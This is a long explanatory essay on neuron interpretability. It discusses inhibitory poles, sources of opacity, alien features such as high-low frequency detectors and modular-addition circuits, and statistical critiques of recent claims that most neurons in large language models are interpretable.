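A researcher who saw only the top examples might describe this neuron as a detector of Border Collie features. That description would fail on pictures that also contained a Leonberger, and the researcher might take its poor precision as a sign that the neuron has no clear rule. Adding "unless there are Leonberger features" would be a short, testable fix. To find this exception, the researcher has to look at the inputs with the lowest values before the nonlinearity.

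Overlooking this half of a rule can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin images in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch, then used a standard method to stop it from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they put patches on malignant lesions, the network classified only 17% of them as malignant, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Training it to ignore both the patch and its absence raised this to 43%.

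However, their definition is very broad, because a neuron "encodes the absence" of any concept that lowers its activation, even if the suppression serves no purpose. In the green-pixel network, red pixels suppressed the output for "green" although they were irrelevant to the task. The definition also needs care with gated neurons, because an input at the bottom of the activation range may be activating the negative pole rather than suppressing anything.

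### What real opacity could be

Some neurons may remain unexplained after all these tests. There are at least four possible reasons, and the form an explanation would have to take depends on which one applies.

A short list can describe a neuron with two or three unrelated functions, so that neuron isn't opaque. A neuron with 200 functions would need a list too long to count as a short description, even if each one were simple. The boundary depends on how long a description the researcher will accept.

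**The neuron may be one part of a code spread over many neurons.** Suppose a network numbers the days of the week from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday) and stores the number in binary across three neurons. One neuron would fire on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, and another on Tuesday, Wednesday, Saturday and Sunday. Searching either neuron's examples would not reveal a natural category, but the three neurons are easy to explain as a group, because together they give the number of the day.

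A neuron's activation pattern may be **noise** left over from its random initial weights, because changing them would not have reduced the training loss. The neuron still responds the same way whenever it gets the same input. But it should have no counterpart in other training runs, and removing it along with its likely backups should not hurt the model's performance. If both are true, the neuron has no function to find, and it may be enough to describe it as unused.

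The network may do something useful with a computation that doesn't divide into features, so that no neuron, direction or small group of neurons represents a property. This would be the most serious kind of opacity, because choosing better units to analyze would not remove it.

### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that the last possibility deserves more attention. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, a claim now supported by considerable evidence. But Smith disputes the much stronger view that a long enough list of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand on its own, would completely describe a model.

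One objection is that the world may not divide naturally into simple concepts. A larger dictionary of concepts can also be a worse explanation. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six entries describe this, but a larger dictionary could list all nine combinations, such as "red square", and obscure that the model combines two properties.

Another objection is that parts of a network might have a role but no meaning in terms of the input. Many computer programs, for example, use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the data, and only someone who understands the program would know what it was for.

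One objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player might look up a mental rule for how knights move, but applying that rule can't always require looking up another. At some point, the player must simply be disposed to apply the rule correctly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If a long search leads it to choose a move, the final preference is explicit, but the reasons for it may not be recorded in any part smaller than the whole system.

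One reply is that AlphaZero, unlike language models, has a built-in search procedure. Smith agrees that finding a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights would be surprising. Smith uses the example only to show that tacit computation is possible, so it isn't evidence of how common such computation is.

Another reply is that no current experiment could distinguish a network without features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith thinks the two are distinguishable in principle. A structure that clearly performs some function but can't be broken down into separate directions by anyone would count against the strong hypothesis. Researchers have already reported features that need more than one direction. But a defender can widen the definition of "feature" to include each new case, so no result can refute the hypothesis until that definition is fixed.

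Defenders can also point out that searches for directions have often succeeded. These successes support the weaker view that many properties have a direction, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the network because researchers tend to report the units they managed to interpret.

The counter may be the most useful of Smith's examples for someone studying a single neuron. People would probably fail to predict from passages of text when it fires, and an explainer would find nothing in common among its top examples. Yet anyone who has worked out what the surrounding neurons do could describe it briefly as a neuron that "counts how many times the step has run".

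## Features that looked alien and were later understood

The counter would make sense to anyone who knew the surrounding program, but other neurons may stay unexplained because people lack the relevant concept. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI listed this possibility among the limits of their 2023 method and gave two reasons to expect such alien features. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so the model may track statistical patterns that are useful for nothing else. It may also have found abstractions that people haven't discovered, such as a family of parallel ideas in fields nobody has connected.

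A hypothetical neuron that fires on words writers rarely follow with a comma illustrates the first reason. People have never needed a name for this group of words, but they could learn to recognise its members. The second reason is more exciting, because explaining a neuron that looks alien for this reason would teach us about the world as well as the network. But the top examples would look like a jumble in both cases.

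### Neurons that compare fine and coarse detail

InceptionV1 has fifteen neurons, one layer before its curve detectors, that nobody had predicted. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animals, and it is easy to guess how a vision system would use them. The top examples for one of the fifteen neurons were stranger, and included the mesh of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick and the text of a watermark.

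Schubert and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the images that make this neuron fire share a contrast in spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness changes from point to point. Each image has fine detail on one side and is smooth or blurred on the other. Often the detailed side is an object in focus and the other side is the background. The neuron also fires where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on the same music player, so it would be wrong to describe it as detecting the edges of objects.

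The researchers tested this in much the same way as the curve detectors. Images generated to activate the neurons always showed the contrast, even when the researchers tried to make the images varied. They then drew their own patterns, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded mainly to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

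The weights gave an independent check. The strongest inputs to all these detectors come from the same two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The coarse group excites a detector on the side where the detector responds to coarse detail and inhibits it on the other side, while the fine group does the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for a different angle.

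The next layer also gives a reason to group these firings together. Of the twenty neurons there most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to find boundaries. Many of these eight ignore which side has the finer detail, as one would expect if the change in detail itself marks where one object ends and another begins. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other networks, each about 30% of the way through the layers.

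These neurons were only mildly alien. "Spatial frequency" was already a standard term, and photographers have long called the look of an out-of-focus background "bokeh". But people had not thought of a vision system comparing the two sides.

Brains may do something similar. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate twenty images per neuron that should all excite it strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. They did not start from a hypothesis about spatial frequency.

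For many neurons, the generated images had two parts, one that had to contain a fixed pattern and one that could contain any piece of a particular texture. The texture part had the finer detail in about 77% of the neurons examined. In the same mice, the images produced responses that averaged 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image, not far below the 85% that the network predicted. Ordinary photographs that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the generated images were produced much weaker responses.

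To test whether such neurons respond to boundaries, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. In 99% of cases, the image that most excited a neuron contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39% of neurons, only in the angle of the stripes for 22%, and in both for most of the rest. However, this experiment used only the predictive network, which is a convolutional network like InceptionV1 and might share some of its biases. The match is also partial, because the mouse neurons need a specific pattern on one side, not just coarse detail. They are better described as probably related to the high-low frequency detectors than as the same thing.

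### Addition as rotation

A person who looks at enough pictures might eventually notice the pattern in high-low frequency detectors, but the next case took mathematics to understand. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0, 100 + 20 is 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained on these sums. Such networks first memorise the training examples and then, much later, suddenly get new sums right, which researchers call grokking. By that point they must have some general method, but a list of a neuron's top examples would reveal little about it.

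Suppose a neuron fires most strongly when the answer to the sum is 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78 or 105. These numbers look arbitrary, but multiplying each by 42 and dividing by 113 leaves remainders of 0, 110, 1, 111, 2, 112 and 3, which are seven neighbours on a clock with 113 positions. The neuron's activation follows a wave that completes 42 cycles as the answer goes once around the clock, and it is highest at the whole-number answers closest to a peak of the wave.

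Nanda and colleagues found such waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The networks relied on only a few frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number at three to eight. For each frequency k, the network represents a number a as the point at angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means turning by one angle and then the other.

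*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network first computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb. Its attention and MLP layers combine them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the position of the sum on the circle without ever having added a and b as ordinary numbers. It gives each possible answer c the score

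cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. For example, when k = 42, an answer that is off by 35 scores 0.998. If the network adds up the scores for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer gets 5 and this wrong answer gets about 1.5.

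To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves in both the activations and the weights, and removed chosen frequencies to see which ones the network's answers depended on. They also used the explanation to measure how far the method had developed at each point in training. The method developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement on new sums, and training later removed what the network had memorised. This is unusually good evidence, because an explanation of how the finished network adds numbers also made sense of its sudden improvement during training.

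Not every network that learns modular addition uses this method, and changing the training settings can change which method a network learns. This method also appears outside text models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves combined by the same identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier and less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this impression came from the analysis, because researchers had broken the activations down into waves suited to addition. Multiplication needs waves that run through the numbers in a different order.

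A seven-hour clock can illustrate this order. Successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so every number except 0 has an exponent. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches 12 − 7 = 5. Exponents wrap around too, so multiplication becomes modular addition. When the researchers put the numbers in this order, a few frequencies were enough and the neurons grouped cleanly by frequency. The length of the description depended on the vocabulary, as with Goodman's "grue".

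### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Mathematicians already knew the trigonometry, but *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) looked for chess concepts that no person had. It studied AlphaZero, which plays better than any human. Earlier work had found signs of familiar ideas in chess programs, such as the safety of the king.

Schut et al. (2023) searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, to remove meaningless directions. They then compared each concept with the patterns in human games to remove familiar ones. This left a set of unnamed candidate concepts, each illustrated by chess positions.

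Their students were four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*). The players solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concept, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. The players' results improved, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves, although it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was (Newsroom America, 2026, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*).

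So the grandmasters partly met the standard of prediction but did not clearly meet the standard of description. Their scores could also have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style in general. One could check this by teaching a player one concept and testing them on puzzles for another. If they improve just as much on those puzzles, what they learned was not specific to the concept they were taught.

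The choice of students also matters. Been Kim, who worked on the study, draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their current ability. A concept that a world champion can learn may be too hard for a club player, however many puzzles the club player solves. Some concepts may so far be too hard for everyone. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and in 2025 Hewitt and colleagues still considered the general concept behind the move not understood.

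### Image features that people still can't see

Image classifiers use some patterns that predict the right label but that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that many of these changes alter real features that people don't notice.

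Their definition is simplest with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary may make the worst small change δ to every image:

average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs, but changes too small for people to notice can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

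To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of, for example, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing each new label at random, and trained a new network on the altered images alone. To a person, nearly all the labels are wrong, yet the new network classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and normal training gives 95%.

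In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, got the label of the next class on the list. Anything the network learned from the visible animal would now mislead it on the test, but it still scored 44%. The slight alterations must therefore carry information that also holds for unaltered images of cats.

Part of this information appears to lie in the fine detail of images. Wang (2020), in *High frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, split photographs into coarse and fine detail. For some photographs, a network recognised the fine part, which looks almost blank to a person, but not the coarse part, which looks like the original. *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also discusses evidence that networks rely on fine patterns that people can't perceive, though it criticises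 many earlier experiments for defining "high frequency" too loosely.

"Some fine pattern typical of cats" is hardly an explanation, because nobody could use it to predict which images will activate a neuron. A short program might describe the pattern better by measuring what people can't see, just as a program can decode base64 into ordinary text. It would have to predict correctly which new images activate the neuron. Until someone writes such a program, these features are a reason not to assume that everything useful to a network will make sense to us once we look harder.

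### Does the cat-and-car neuron detect a V?

The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, may or may not count as a feature that was later understood. In 2020 Olah and colleagues considered whether its inputs share a subtle property and rejected the idea, because images generated to activate the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

Cammarata, a co-author, rejected that reading in October 2026. According to Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026) in *推翻一切！* ("Overturn everything!"), a Chinese news article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape rather than cats or cars. It fires on the pointed faces of foxes, on jets of flame and on the spreading water jets of fireboats. Round things, such as round faces, balls and wheels, suppress it most.

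Cammarata attributes the mistake to the old tool for generating images. Because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs, the tool could raise the neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur. The new version keeps the generated image close to the way real photographs activate the neuron. Cammarata also looked at what suppresses the neuron, which the 2020 account had left out.

Flames and fireboats count against the old reading, since they are neither cats nor cars. The round shapes also support the V explanation, because an explanation that fits both extremes accounts for more evidence. But V shapes are common, appearing in shirt collars, roofs, bent elbows and forked branches. Cats and cars also share other properties, such as paired bright spots. If the flames and fireboats were among the images that suggested the V explanation, they can't also be used to test it.

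A proper test would use new images on which the two explanations disagree.

| New image | If the neuron detects a V | If it detects cat faces, car fronts and paws |
|---|---|---|
| A plain drawing of a V | strong firing | little or none |
| A slice of pizza | strong firing | little or none |
| A flat-faced Persian cat | weak firing | strong firing |
| The front of a square van | weak firing | strong firing |
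| A fox's outline filled with brick texture | strong firing | weak firing |

Before running the test, researchers have to define a V. A fox's face narrows towards the bottom and a flame towards the top, so they must specify whether direction matters and which angles and sizes count. People who don't know how the neuron responded should then mark the V shapes in its top examples, in random photographs and in the top examples of other neurons in the layer. If they mark a V in 70% of random photographs, Vs in eight of the ten top examples would be little evidence that the neuron responds to the shape.

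The answer may well be mixed. If drawn Vs raised the activation to a third of the level that cat faces reach, the shape would be part of what the neuron detects, and the whiskers might be another part. For the curve detectors, simple drawings were enough.

The weights could help distinguish a discovery from a story told afterwards. If the neuron detects a V, its inputs should include detectors for slanting lines, arranged so that the lines meet. Later neurons for foxes and fireboats should respond positively to it, and those for balls should respond negatively. If its main inputs are instead detectors for eyes, fur and headlights, the reading from 2020 was closer to the truth. The generated images alone aren't enough to resolve this, since the dispute is partly about which of them to trust.

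### Uninterpretable to whom?

If the V passes these tests, it seems natural to say that the neuron was already interpretable in 2020, because the network hasn't changed since then. Similarly, tablets in the ancient Greek script Linear B were readable even before scholars deciphered the script in 1952. But anyone could claim that any unexplained neuron is interpretable, and no number of failed searches would disprove the claim.

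We could instead call a neuron interpretable only if people understand it now. It would then be easy to show that a neuron is uninterpretable, but the label would describe researchers' current understanding. The neurons that multiply numbers, like AlphaFold's unknown structure, would have become interpretable as soon as someone understood them. If a paper reported a rise in the share of interpretable neurons, networks might have become clearer, or researchers might have become better at reading them.

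One remedy is for the claim to name the explainer, the evidence, the budget and the standard. Instead of "the neuron is uninterpretable", a researcher could write "three raters, each with 20 top examples and two minutes, found no rule that covered 80% of them". This remains true if somebody explains the neuron a year later, and the next researcher can see from it what is worth trying, such as more time, near-misses or a different kind of mathematics.

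This makes the observer part of the claim, but the claim can still tell us something about the neurons. Some letters on an optician's chart are easier to read than others from the standard distance. Similarly, if one explainer with a fixed budget can explain twice as many neurons in one network as in another, the difference lies in the networks. If a new explainer gets a better result on a new network, a researcher can run it on the old network to find out whether the explainer or the network accounts for the improvement.

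The budget should include training, since champions could learn the AlphaZero concepts after studying examples. It should also specify who has to understand the result. According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, but he thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break them into manageable pieces. If an AI system can explain a neuron to another AI system but no person can follow the explanation, the neuron is interpretable only to those systems.

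### New words for machine concepts

When the search succeeds but the description is too long to be much use, Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing a word for the concept. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept the two seem to share will differ on close inspection. In 2017, OpenAI reported a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

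A new name also makes a concept easier to combine with others. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description could often replace a new word, but without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. We would also lose "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, once Schubert and colleagues had the name "high-low frequency detector", they could ask which boundary detectors use such neurons and whether other networks have them.

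Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One word represented a human concept of response length, so users could control length by including the word in a prompt. Another, good_M, represented the model's own concept of a good response, and using it in prompts gave some insight into that concept.

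However, a word that works in a prompt shows only that the model has the concept. People still have to learn it. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) had earlier proposed that the AI system teach them. When the shared vocabulary lacks a concept, the system would point to the relevant parts of a situation and use methods from tutoring software until the person had learned it.

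New words also bring back the problem of "glorp", the made-up term for whatever a neuron responds to. Such a name can make an unexplained neuron sound explained. But a word that people have learned should let them classify inputs they have never seen. One test is to teach the word to two people from separate sets of examples and ask both about the same new inputs. If their answers match each other and the neuron's activations much more often than expected by chance, the word has a meaning that people can share, even if neither person can define it.

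## Judging the claim that most neurons in a model are interpretable

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated how many neurons people can already understand in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The estimate comes from what the essay calls preliminary audits. It counts poles and sorts them by how many "jobs", or functions, each one has.

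| Verdict | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The estimate has no separate category for polysemantic poles. Either these poles are among the 2–4%, or the audits found hardly any.

Cammarata warns that the shares depend on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks. A neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so lowering the cut-off adds several offshoots to its one main job. In Cammarata's experience, a lower cut-off mostly adds related things like these and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which equals the 90% and the 7% combined.

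Some apparent second functions were artifacts of the tools used to study the neurons. The Titanic neuron's "unrelated" firings often came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Taking the next word into account is reasonable, and the "John" neuron needed the same correction, but it gives every unit another way to pass. If a meaningless unit has a 10% chance of seeming consistent in what fires it and an independent 10% chance of seeming consistent in what comes next, it has a 19% chance of passing on at least one count. Any baseline therefore needs to be judged on both counts as well.

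Cammarata doesn't think the single score matters much, and included it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. He cares more about why different things share a neuron.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's answer is a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new triggers during training that are related to the ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might not see how "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected.

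If superposition were the cause of the mixture, knowing one thing a neuron responds to would tell us little about the others. The theory of superposition predicts that a smaller network will have more neurons that respond to unrelated things, while Cammarata expects its neurons to respond to broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for different cars.

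He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader categories in the small ones. In the improved network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original, although both networks had the same size and training data. He also returned to the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature in those neurons, later neurons should have recovered it from their combination, but he found none that did.

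The experiment with different sizes provides the best of this evidence, because its results could have supported the rival account. However, it concerns an image classifier, and the same person proposed the explanation and judged the neurons.

A person free to invent the steps in between could also explain almost any mixture of concepts, including cats and cars, as the result of gradual growth. Suppose a judge would accept 20 other concepts as related to any given one. Up to 420 concepts are then within two steps of it, and up to 8,420 are within three. In a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, two-step chains would connect at most about 4% of random pairs, but three-step chains could connect most of them.

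The record of training limits this freedom, because recursive generalization predicts an order. "Diy" should begin to activate the neuron after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Researchers can check this on models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have released saved copies from many stages of training. Two findings would count heavily against the explanation:

- Many neurons acquire two strong triggers with no link between them, or acquire the link only after both.
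- Raters who don't know which triggers belong together find a neuron's old and new triggers no more related than triggers from two different neurons.

The researchers would have to decide beforehand which relations count, such as a shared spelling, a shared meaning or the same next word. One neuron that breaks the pattern wouldn't refute a claim about most neurons. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held everywhere he has watched neurons grow, and that even the least readable neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory". Blind raters could test whether other people also judge the territory to be adjacent.

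### Sparsity and modes

Tigges and colleagues published the technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They named three results, any of which would have shown neurons to be a poor unit of study, and then tested for each: single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, their extreme firings are too varied for a short description, or descriptions can't predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

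Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, runs on every token. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

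An average like this can result from very different kinds of damage. If the loss was 2 before the ablation, it rose by 0.058. Spread evenly, that rise would lower the probability of each correct next token by about 6%. If the entire rise fell on one token in a hundred, the probability there would drop to about 1/330 of what it was. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, presumably the small positive ones that occur when both of a gated neuron's sums are negative. The "again" neuron's readable firings are of this kind, so it is risky to assume that small activations are unimportant.

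Still, they found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Work from Transluce independently supports sparsity. Arora and colleagues left about 200 neurons active in Llama 3.1 8B, held the others at their average values, and preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many units. But choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower task than predicting every next word in ordinary text.

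To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons were affected when it did. They grouped similar traces into clusters called modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. "Most" could mean much less than 90%, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

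The number of modes depends on how the researchers compare traces. For the "John" neuron, different earlier neurons probably respond to the password cracker and to the Gospel, while the later neurons may be the same. A method would find two modes if it gave more weight to inputs, and one mode if it gave more weight to outputs.

Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline for this analysis. This comparison is important because a procedure that merges similar traces can find few modes in many kinds of unit. Finding few modes per neuron would be good evidence for neurons only if random directions had clearly more.

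### What 95% accuracy means for a rare firing

To test their descriptions, Tigges and colleagues gave one to a language model judge and asked it whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the neuron fires in 95% of the passages the judge flags.

Suppose half the test passages contained a firing and the judge made mistakes equally often on both kinds. Now give it 10,000 ordinary passages, of which 1% contain a firing. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 passages with a firing, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged passages, or about 16%, contain a real firing. In general,

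share of flags that are real = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of passages with a firing, s is the share of those that the judge flags, and f is the share of the remaining passages that it flags by mistake.

The result also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Each column below corresponds to 95% accuracy on a balanced test.

| Passages with a firing | All errors are missed firings | Errors are symmetric | All errors are false alarms |
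|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 68% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 1% |

The true figure for these descriptions could well be above 16%. Random passages seldom have anything to do with Colorado, so a test against random text is easy, and the judge probably made few false alarms. A collection of articles about American states would contain many near-misses, such as a passage about skiing in Utah. If one passage in ten there contained a firing, and the judge wrongly flagged 30% of the passages without one, only 26% of its flags would be correct.

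"Firing" also needs a definition. Suppose a neuron counts as firing on a passage if its activation on any token is above its 97th percentile. If such tokens were scattered at random, 95% of 100-token passages would contain at least one, and a judge who always answered "yes" would be right on 95% of them. A detection score therefore needs to be reported with the cut-off and the passage length.

Two other tests used the same descriptions. The 73% from the simulation test is a share of only the damage that a simulation could undo. For example, if ablation did 10 units of damage and a simulation could undo at most 6, then 73% means the descriptions undid about 4.4 of the 10.

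In the remaining test, text written using the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is useful causal evidence, since the writer had to know something that makes the neuron fire, but it doesn't show that the description is complete. A neuron with five unrelated triggers could pass even if its description named only one, because text packed with that trigger could activate it more strongly than any natural example.

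### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's automated project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Almost everything about the measurement has changed since 2023, so the roughly fiftyfold rise in the reported share doesn't show that a larger share of neurons is now interpretable.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
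|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the percentage counts | neurons | poles |
| Explainer | GPT-4, shown five excerpts per neuron | audits with newer tools |
| Requirement | a simulator using the description predicts the activations well | the pole has one main job |
| Activations | top examples, often mixed with random text | those above a cut-off, which affects the result |

The 90% and 1.7% figures differ most in their requirements. "Fires on the Titanic" may correctly describe what a neuron mainly does and still predict its activations badly, because it doesn't specify which token in the sentence the neuron fires on, or how strongly. Such a neuron would count towards the 90% but could easily fall outside the 1.7%.

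Even within the OpenAI project, the share depended on the measure. About 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons qualified under the most generous measure, but only about 1,000 had a description scoring at least 0.8. Cammarata also contrasts his estimate with the median score of 0 out of 14 for neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which used yet another rubric.

Researchers could apply both procedures to both models to find out how much of the rise comes from the networks. If the 2026 audit found one main job for 80% of the poles in GPT-2 XL, most of the rise would come from the method. If it found one for 10%, newer networks would be much easier to interpret. Transluce's higher scores for Llama 3.1 8B aren't enough to separate the two causes, because the scoring had changed too.

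### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. inneratom-ai extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 dense and six with experts. For each model, the researchers found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within a fixed limit of 2.9%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The other dense families showed the same pattern.

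| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The results are consistent with the 90% estimate, because a neuron can have one clear function however many others are active beside it. But they make the estimate less useful for explaining a prediction. If the same shares held for the largest Gemma 3 model, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would number about 5,700 to 11,400 on every token. Explaining one prediction completely would also require combining more than 250,000 descriptions.

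The study also corrects the sparsity figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. Including its neurons, which all stayed active, raises the share to about 18%, consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons (832 of 4,608). When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse.

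The router may also make neurons in experts look more interpretable than they are. inneratom-ai called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, and found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. An expert that receives mostly punctuation has few distinct tokens to respond to. In two of the models, the researchers grouped the same tokens by similarity, using the standard k-means algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

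The neurons' descriptions can still be true. If an expert only ever receives punctuation, its neurons never fire on anything else, and a full explanation would include routing to that expert as one of the conditions for firing. The researchers haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token. The objection doesn't apply to the 90% estimate, which is for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both designs.

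The companion paper's tests can't directly confirm the 90% figure because they used a different model and measured other things. inneratom-ai plans to test the figure with a labelling study and has asked Goodfire to critique the sparsity results.

### The choice of test texts

Any such estimate also depends on which texts researchers searched for firings. testingthewaters asked what Goodfire's collection of prompts and documents contained. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where people need them most. Years earlier, the BERT study found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one dataset to the next.

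testingthewaters suggested several kinds of text for a harder test:

- puzzles with a randomly generated hidden rule, where the model has to work out the pattern from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards

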